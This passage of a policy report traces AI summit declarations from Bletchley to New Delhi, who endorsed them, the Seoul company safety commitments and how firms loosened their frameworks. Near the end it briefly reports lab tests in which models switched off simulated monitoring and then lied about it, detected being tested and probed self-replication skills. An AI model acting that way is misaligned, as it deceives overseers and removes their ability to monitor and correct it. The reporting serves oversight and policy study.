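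| Paris statement, 11 February 2025 | None; the one named risk is to "information integrity" | Continue work on transparency, align efforts with the UN's | None | Lists other AI events, but not the next summit |
| New Delhi Declaration, 19 February 2026 | None; no mention of risk | Continue cooperating on voluntary initiatives | None | None |

The last column matters most for an emergency. At Bletchley Park, governments listed "future international AI Safety Summits" among the places where they might act on frontier risks, and agreed to keep their understanding up to date as capabilities increased. This is as close as any of the texts comes to a provision for changed circumstances, but it does not define what would count as a change or make anyone responsible for calling a meeting. The Paris signatories looked forward to a summit in Kigali and a UNESCO forum on ethics, but did not mention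 the next summit in their own series, although its host, India, was co-chairing the Paris summit.

### Who endorsed what

Newspapers and governments agree on how many countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and the two Seoul texts. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined them on 23 October 2024. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' text. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* also gives 27 as the number of countries that endorsed the ministers' text.

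Press counts of the Paris declaration's signatories range from 58 to 61 countries. The Élysée, the French president's office, issued two lists, both dated 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit. Its English list is numbered to 58 but includes Estonia twice, so it contains only 57 countries. The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) names Estonia once and adds Cambodia, so it lists 58 countries, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published a copy with the same 58.

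So 58 is the right figure for the day of the summit. Climate Action counted 61 countries, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories of all kinds. More governments probably joined after the Élysée issued its lists. The English list may also have caused some confusion, because its 73 entries include organisations such as UNESCO and the software company Hugging Face.

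Late endorsements certainly explain the different country counts for the New Delhi declaration. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that on 21 February 2026 the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced endorsements from 86 countries and two international organisations. An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) lists 87 countries because Bangladesh had joined. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the number to 89 by 24 February. The external affairs ministry's list has 90, with Colombia added. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Headlines that gave 88 or 91 included them in the total.

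| Text | Countries that endorsed it |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (28, later 29) | Africa: Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda. Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States. Asia and the Middle East: China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates. Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom. Oceania: Australia, later New Zealand |
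| Seoul Declaration (10) | The G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (27) | The original Bletchley countries without Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand |
| Paris statement (58) | All 27 EU members. Africa: Djibouti, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa. Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay. Asia and the Middle East: Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Kazakhstan, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand, United Arab Emirates. Rest of Europe and the Caucasus: Armenia, Monaco, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine, Vatican. Oceania: Australia, New Zealand |
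| New Delhi Declaration (90) | All 27 EU members. Africa: Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles, Tanzania. Americas: Bolivia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago, United States. Asia and the Middle East: Bangladesh, Bhutan, Cambodia, China, India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Maldives, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Sri Lanka, Tajikistan, United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan. Rest of Europe and the Caucasus: Albania, Armenia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Russia, Serbia, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom. Oceania: Australia, Fiji, New Zealand |

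Nineteen countries have endorsed every declaration, not counting the leaders' text at Seoul, which only a small group negotiated. The United States, China and Britain are not among them. The United States and China have endorsed the same text only twice, at Bletchley Park and in New Delhi.

### China at Seoul

China took part in the ministers' session at Seoul but did not sign the agreement, as MLex (2024), a news service on regulation, and The Independent reported. The Chinese government does not seem to have publicly explained why. Bhatti did not mention the missing signature when he told the Commons about the agreement.

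One possible reason is that the organisers had invited China only to the second day. The ministers' text opens by building on priorities that leaders had discussed "on day 1", so China would have been endorsing the conclusions of a meeting to which it had not been invited. China may also have disliked the content. This was the text with the most detail on severe risks, and in it ministers recognised their role in promoting outside evaluation of models that could pose such risks. A government that regards its leading AI companies as a strategic asset could well be wary of such evaluation. References to human rights are a less likely reason, because China had accepted similar wording at Bletchley Park.

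Whatever the reason, China did not turn against the summit series. It endorsed the Paris statement nine months later. At the Paris summit, Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries to safeguard security, according to Hong Kong's public broadcaster (RTHK, 2025).

### The United States and Britain in Paris

The United States gave no official explanation for not signing the Paris statement, according to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster. The best guide to its reasons is the speech Vice-President Vance made at the summit. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", complained about the legal costs that European rules impose on companies, and said that some moderation of online content could amount to "authoritarian censorship".

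The Paris statement does not impose the regulation Vance objected to, but several passages would have been unwelcome to his government. Signatories wanted to avoid "market concentration" in an industry that American companies lead. They endorsed a larger role for the United Nations and listed gender equality and sustainability among their concerns. They also promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity, the only kind of risk they still named, which could mean the content moderation that Vance had attacked.

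Britain gave brief reasons. The prime minister's spokesman cited the national interest, and a government spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security.

The United States and Britain declined to sign for partly opposite reasons. Vance objected that governments were doing too much about AI, while Britain objected that the declaration did too little about security. Britain may also have wanted to avoid splitting from Washington, and it is hard to tell from outside how much each reason mattered. Its stated reason is at least consistent with the declaration, which contains almost nothing about dangerous capabilities.

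Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Élysée's lists. Their absence attracted far less attention, since none of them is home to a company like OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

People outside government were also dissatisfied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "greater focus and urgency" on several topics given the pace of the technology. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that many experts feared deeper divisions between countries.

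### Why the United States came back in New Delhi

A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. It does not seem to have published its reasons. The same administration was in office, so the most likely explanation is that the declaration's text differed from the previous year's.

The New Delhi Declaration omits nearly everything in the Paris statement that might have troubled Washington. It contains nothing about market concentration, information integrity, gender equality or the United Nations. It describes action on AI as "voluntary" ten times, and it includes respect for national sovereignty and support for industry-led measures. It also has much that the Americans liked. Their delegation had come to promote the adoption of AI, and signatories declared that "wide-scale adoption" had unprecedented potential for economic and social development. The delegation also warned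 against centralised global control of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle, and nothing in the declaration moves towards it.

India, the host, also wanted broad agreement. Deccan Chronicle reports that the Indian government pointed out that earlier summits, including the one in Paris, had failed to reach consensus. A host that wants everyone to sign a declaration has good reason to remove anything an important participant might refuse.

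India had settled most of the wording before the summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated to member states on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, contains a draft that already had the voluntary and non-binding language. Apart from corrections to the English, the draft matches the final text almost word for word. It is marked "revised", so earlier versions may have been stronger, but there is no sign that the United States won concessions at the summit itself.

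The Paris statement had followed a similar schedule. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all the member states' delegations had approved the endorsement by the evening of 6 February, a day after the vote began and four days before the summit opened. By the time leaders meet, they can usually only accept the text or decline to endorse it. This schedule suits a summit planned a year ahead, but a government would find it very difficult to add a new danger to the declaration in the final week.

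### Did agreement widen because the warnings faded?

The five declarations give some support to the idea that governments stopped mentioning risk so that more countries would sign. The first warned of catastrophe and had a small group of signatories, while the last had 90 and did not mention risk. However, the lists of signatories support this idea less well than the totals suggest.

The totals exaggerate the growth in the number of countries endorsing the declarations. At Bletchley Park the EU endorsed the declaration as a body, but only six of its members also did so under their own names. In Paris all 27 did. The other 21 members make up more than half of the 36 countries that endorsed the Paris statement and were not among the original 28. Counting every EU member at each summit gives totals of 49 at Bletchley Park, 49 for the ministers' text at Seoul, 58 in Paris and 90 in New Delhi.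 This method favours the earlier texts, because a country does less by letting the EU endorse a text on its behalf than by signing it. But it shows that most of the real expansion came in New Delhi.

Who was invited explains much of the rest. Every country represented at Bletchley Park endorsed the declaration, including the part about catastrophic harm, but countries that weren't invited had no chance to refuse. The Paris summit had participants from more than 100 countries, and its statement received 58 endorsements. A larger share of those present endorsed the Bletchley Declaration than the Paris statement.

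The order of events also doesn't fit a simple trade of severe-risk language for American support. Governments dropped severe risk from the declarations between Seoul and Paris, but the United States and Britain did not sign the Paris text. The United States signed again in New Delhi, when there was no language on severe risk left to remove. Between Paris and New Delhi, governments cut material on regulation, equality and the UN, and the resulting vagueness on those subjects did help to bring the United States back.

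The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley Declaration, which includes the word "catastrophic", when the subject was new to most diplomats and relations between the two countries were poor. They could do so partly because the declaration required so little of them. The ministers' statement at Seoul was more specific, and China did not sign it. On this evidence, governments find it easy to admit that a danger exists, but harder to agree when other governments want to define the danger and set a date for acting on it. China has not given its reasons, and one refusal is weak evidence for a general rule, but it does show that a stronger text may lose signatories.

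The omission can still do harm, because a government can endorse the New Delhi text without saying whether it believes AI could cause a catastrophe. Of the 90 countries on the list, 63 have not endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, even after New Zealand's late endorsement. If the risk rose, diplomats would have to start from the beginning with those 63.

### The argument for breadth

Many governments would not see the later texts as a decline. In a speech to the Paris summit, published by the United Nations, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported hopes that the meeting would help middle powers shape the technology instead of leaving its benefits to a few American and Chinese companies. Some who held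 those hopes left with mixed feelings because the week had produced large investments but few commitments.

Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, seven the Paris statement and twelve the New Delhi statement. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed the New Delhi statement, and few recent documents of any kind have had the support of all four. Russia matters in particular because it has serious scientific and military resources and had endorsed none of the earlier texts. Broad membership is important because a measure against a dangerous technology works badly if companies can move to a country that never agreed to it.

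Access can also help with safety. A government without its own experts and computing power cannot check a developer's claims, so it has to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous. The Trusted AI Commons, one of the platforms that signatories recognised in New Delhi, is meant to collect testing tools, benchmarks and good practice for anyone to use. It is voluntary, and the declaration sets no funding or deadline for it, but poorer countries would benefit more from a working version than from more text about catastrophic risk.

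Adding more signatories has limited value. Bhatti pointed out that the 28 countries at Bletchley Park already represented most of the world's population, since they included China and India. They also included the countries where nearly all frontier AI is built. The newer signatories add legitimacy and bring in places where companies might otherwise move, but most could do little by themselves to restrain a frontier developer.

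The stronger objection is that governments did not have to choose between addressing severe risk and widening access. At Bletchley Park, they covered catastrophic harm, the digital divide, development and the UN's goals for reducing poverty in one short text. The Seoul ministers' statement covered both biological weapons and help for developing countries. The New Delhi Declaration could have included a sentence on severe risk without weakening its passages on access, though one or two governments might then have declined to sign.

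The oldest declaration is therefore still the most useful one for a government that wants to raise the alarm today. Its signatories include the United States, China, Britain, India and the next two hosts, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that the harm could be catastrophic and that future summits were a place to act on it, and none of them has formally withdrawn its endorsement. But the United States has changed presidents since the declaration, and an American official could answer that the current administration never agreed to it.

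## What the AI companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most specific promise that companies or governments made in the summit series. Each company would decide in advance how much risk was intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments are voluntary and include no penalty for breaking them.

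### What the companies signed

Ten of the signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

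Each company had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit. A safety framework is a company's written policy on how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and what it will do about the results. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. It has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four contain the central rule:

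1. The company assesses a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them.
3. It explains how it will keep the risks below those thresholds.
4. If it cannot do so, it undertakes "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The other paragraphs are about keeping the promise and being open about it. A company should assign staff and money to the work, report publicly on its progress, and explain how outsiders are involved. It may withhold details that would increase risk or give away too much commercial information, but should share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

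Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and must explain how it chose them. Under the definitions, it should be possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached, which is the main safeguard against meaningless thresholds. The companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish their reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it.

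### One threshold, from test to decision

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, quotes a threshold from the version in force that year. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

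Anthropic tests for this ability in several ways. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it ran "uplift trials", which measure how much a model helps novices with a task. It also tested how well the model could automate acquiring a pathogen and scored it on a public set of laboratory biology questions.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025). It had not shown that the model was over the threshold either. But since October 2024 the policy had required Anthropic to show that a model was still well short of a threshold, so the uncertainty was enough to call for stronger protection.

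The policy named that protection in advance as ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. One part is tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The other part makes it harder to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's plans for this included limiting who could use the model in sensitive ways, filtering questions and answers automatically, reviewing conversations later, and quickly fixing the filters when somebody found a way around them.

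The decision belonged to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The company released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections switched on as a precaution.

This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. It is weaker evidence for the central rule, because the safeguards were ready and Anthropic never had to choose between its threshold and its product. Anthropic also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged whether the safeguards were good enough. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3, it amended the policy so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision.

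Other thresholds are harder to test. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

### Different thresholds for the same danger

Several companies have a threshold for biological weapons, but they measure the danger differently. The table is based on the wording METR collected in December 2025.

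| Company | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon |
| OpenAI ("High") | It gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
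| Microsoft ("High") | It gives meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one |
| Meta | It would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios |

OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, so its threshold stays fixed as AI improves. Meta's threshold moves, because a model that gives dangerous help may not "uniquely" enable anything if a rival's model already gives the same help. The same model could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's, even if both companies applied their frameworks correctly.

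### How many companies complied

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, checked whether the original sixteen signatories had publicly fulfilled every component of the promise by the deadline of 10 February 2025. It published letter grades for the companies in its Seoul Commitment Tracker and found that ten had missed at least one component. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN agency for telecommunications, splits the results into six companies that had fully met the commitments, four that had partly met them and six that had fallen short.

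The last six were very probably the companies with no framework, since METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen by March 2025. Publishing a framework did not guarantee a good grade either. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The Midas Project found vague thresholds across the frameworks, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

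Two of the late signatories, Magic and Nvidia, had also published frameworks by March 2025, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty companies. METR still counted the same twelve in December 2025. The eight companies without one were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, although IBM had summarised its existing practices.

All three Chinese signatories are on that list, and Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments. But according to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey, however, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations.

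A framework can also leave out the central rule. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had all three, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nineteen months after Seoul, six of the twenty signatories had a framework with the main parts of the rule that all twenty had accepted.

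METR's count shows whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure strength in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" earned a higher score than tentative wording such as "we may consider". One researcher scored each criterion, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

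Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall was not due to gaps in the science. On the commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI, one of the four, promised only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

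Two of the weakest areas directly concern existential risk. Measures against loss of control had a median score of 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. No company stated the risk it would accept in terms of both the severity and the likelihood of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

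There are reasons to be cautious about the scores. Stelling and colleagues assessed only the written frameworks, so a careful company that wrote little down would score badly. They also compared a young industry with others that have had decades to learn. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other raters have ranked the companies differently.

None of these studies shows whether companies follow their frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that compliance often remains unclear and argued for using outside reviewers. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to use them, although Anthropic's reviewers check whether it followed its procedures, not whether it reached the right decision. Outsiders could see one company's failure to comply. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI promised in its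 framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits.

### Companies that loosened their frameworks

xAI changed its framework soon afterwards. Its draft of February 2025 had specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version in August left those thresholds out. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards.

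Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise in the third version of its framework. The second version had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the third refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company also allowed itself to justify a release by arguing that the release adds little to the risk competitors already pose. Stelling and colleagues note that neither company explained its changes clearly, and that a public text can become weaker while a company's practice stays the same.

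Anthropic made the most important revision on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the original policy as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

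It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case for their own, it will wait until its safety measures match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a promise to stop would matter most.

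The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, to give outside reviewers a nearly complete copy and let them publish their criticisms. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is not a promise to pause.

The reaction was mixed. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. METR's policy director saw the change as more evidence that society was unprepared, and warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in which risk rises gradually, with no clear point at which anyone stops it. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken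 its word, and that some no longer gave such promises any weight.

It is debatable whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul commitment. The rule against developing or deploying a model that cannot be made safe enough has no exception for what competitors do. But signatories may change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and Anthropic published a long explanation. It is hard to believe this was meant to let signatories drop the rule, but nobody is responsible for deciding whether Anthropic broke its commitment.

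The Seoul commitments could have answered Anthropic's argument, since sixteen rivals had accepted the same rule on the same day. But none of them could rely on the others, because each chose its own thresholds and six had published nothing. Alibaba and DeepSeek were also outside the agreement.

### Laws that require a framework

While some companies were loosening their promises, lawmakers began to make frameworks compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, with fines of up to one million dollars per violation. Developers also have 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is very similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to three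 million dollars for repeat violations.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code requires a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so a company must plan ahead.

These laws partly address the complaint about voluntary promises, because a company that publishes a framework in California can no longer ignore it without risking a penalty. They still leave companies a lot of discretion. The Californian law requires developers to describe the thresholds they use but does not set any. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

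A company can also keep its legal framework apart from its voluntary one. Anthropic published a separate compliance document in December 2025, two months before it dropped the pause from its voluntary policy.

### The company commitments in New Delhi

Companies made new promises at the New Delhi summit, five days before Anthropic's revision. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. Leading frontier companies endorsed them, as did Indian developers such as Sarvam and Soket.

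The companies made two voluntary commitments. The first is to share "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, according to LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, so that governments have better evidence for policy on matters such as jobs. The second is to test models in more languages and local settings, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

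Fortune called them "a pair of safety commitments", which is true only in a broad sense. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and multilingual tests could expose this weakness. But neither commitment includes a threshold of intolerable risk or a duty to stop, and the companies did not renew their Seoul promises at the same time.

### What the deadline achieved

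The Seoul deadline very likely led companies to publish safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with one in September 2024. METR's list had twelve in March 2025 and still had twelve that December. The number rose around the deadline and then stopped rising, which is hard to explain without the deadline, though some companies might have published anyway because regulation was coming in Europe and their rivals had already published.

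The deadline worked because compliance was easy to check. Governments had named the companies, the document and the date, so a small non-profit could grade the results within days. The companies that published nothing faced few consequences beyond a bad grade. Governments did not set them a new deadline in the Paris or New Delhi declarations.

Supporters of frameworks also argue that a commitment of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that" lets people prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether one is near. Zhang and colleagues trace this argument to the researcher Holden Karnofsky. Companies can also try out rules that governments later adopt, as happened in California, New York and the European Union. At the time of the Seoul summit, the companies knew far more than most governments about how to test a frontier model, so it made some sense for them to write the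 first drafts.

The objection is that a company with billions of dollars at stake is a poor judge of its own product. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Clauses about competitors make this worse, because if one company lowers its standards, others may treat the lower standards as normal.

The published frameworks have made companies easier to criticise. Outsiders could see xAI's missing thresholds and Anthropic's missing pause only because earlier versions were public. The frameworks have been much less effective at restraining companies under commercial pressure, and the events of February 2026 suggest that companies will tend to give in to that pressure unless their competitors face the same rule. Governments promised at Seoul to work on shared thresholds, but until those exist, each company decides for itself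 when its model has become too dangerous.

Other governments might not hear of that decision. Under the Seoul text, a company is expected to share confidential information with its home government, but not with the host of the next summit. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic promised to notify the American government if a model needed stronger protection than the ordinary standard. G42 promised to give detailed information to the United Arab Emirates government, while Google DeepMind referred only to "appropriate government authorities". Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less for their promises to share information with governments and peers.

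## How governments would learn that the risk has grown

The companies that build frontier AI will often be the first to see that a model has become more dangerous, and they largely decide whom to tell. Governments also have their own sources, including the International AI Safety Report and a network of AI safety institutes, both of which resulted from the summits. Other evidence comes from a United Nations scientific panel and from incident reports.

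| Source | Who gathers the evidence | How often | Who approves the findings | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | An independent writing team under Yoshua Bengio | Yearly, with shorter updates since October 2025 | The writers, with Bengio responsible for the result | Makes no policy recommendations |
| AI safety institutes | Government testers | Whenever they test a model | Each institute and its government | Depend on access to models; may keep results secret |
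| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed | Yearly, with briefs on urgent subjects | The panel itself | Prescribes no policy and leaves out military AI |
| Incident reports | Companies, outside evaluators and public databases | As incidents come to light | Whoever publishes the report | Miss whatever companies fail to notice or disclose |

### The International AI Safety Report

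The assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park first appeared as an interim report. Computer Weekly noted that experts in the report were already divided over extreme risks such as AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. The first full edition followed in January 2025. AI can change a lot in a year, so in October 2025 the team began to publish shorter Key Updates. The first covered new capabilities, according to the second, which appeared that November in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) series and covered ways of managing risk.

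The second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out on 3 February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it. Advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on a draft, as did companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to accept, so no government or company could veto a finding. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities. An American administration that disliked the conclusions could therefore say it had no part in them.

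Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and are in a setting that gives them the opportunity. In February 2026 they concluded that current systems were not capable enough. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, still lost track of long jobs and could not reliably complete the steps needed to copy themselves onto new computers. In laboratory tests, however, models had switched off simulated monitoring and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

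The evidence about what AI models know about biological weapons is better than the evidence about how much danger this knowledge creates. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Whether such help would let a novice make a weapon is much harder to find out, because testing this directly could break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers instead measure how much AI helps people with similar but harmless work, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Early studies found little or no benefit, but a more recent one found a substantial benefit. Some experts think that the difficulty of getting equipment and materials would still stop most novices.

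The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer, because criminals and state-backed groups were already using AI in them. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues knew of no attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but they considered only evidence from before December 2025.

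Experts disagree most deeply about loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never gain the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. Experts also disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in cybersecurity.

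Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. They describe governments as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may produce rules that do not work and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Science can clarify that choice, but it cannot determine how much economic growth is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. Omitting recommendations also has a diplomatic advantage. China, India and the European Union regulate AI differently, yet all can nominate advisers to a scientific assessment. If the text called for a pause or a licensing system, governments would have a reason to dispute the evidence behind it.

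But a government can welcome the findings and do nothing. Vaishnaw, the Indian technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 edition that safety and security "remain critical priorities". Sixteen days after it came out, governments left risk out of the New Delhi Declaration altogether. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) had announced that the findings would inform discussions at the summit. But the declaration's wording was nearly final within a week of that announcement, which left very little time for the findings to change it. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio thought efforts to reduce the risks were lagging and that it was now up to policymakers to act.

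### The AI safety institutes

Bengio's team reviews existing research, whereas the AI safety institutes can test models themselves. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent that leaders issued at Seoul. Its founding members, which did not include China, were institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

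Britain's institute, now the AI Security Institute, has already supplied evidence for the summits. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o on skills that a system would need to copy itself without help. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power but were less consistent on the others. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by Bengio and colleagues, uses these results. The institute also helps to provide the report's secretariat.

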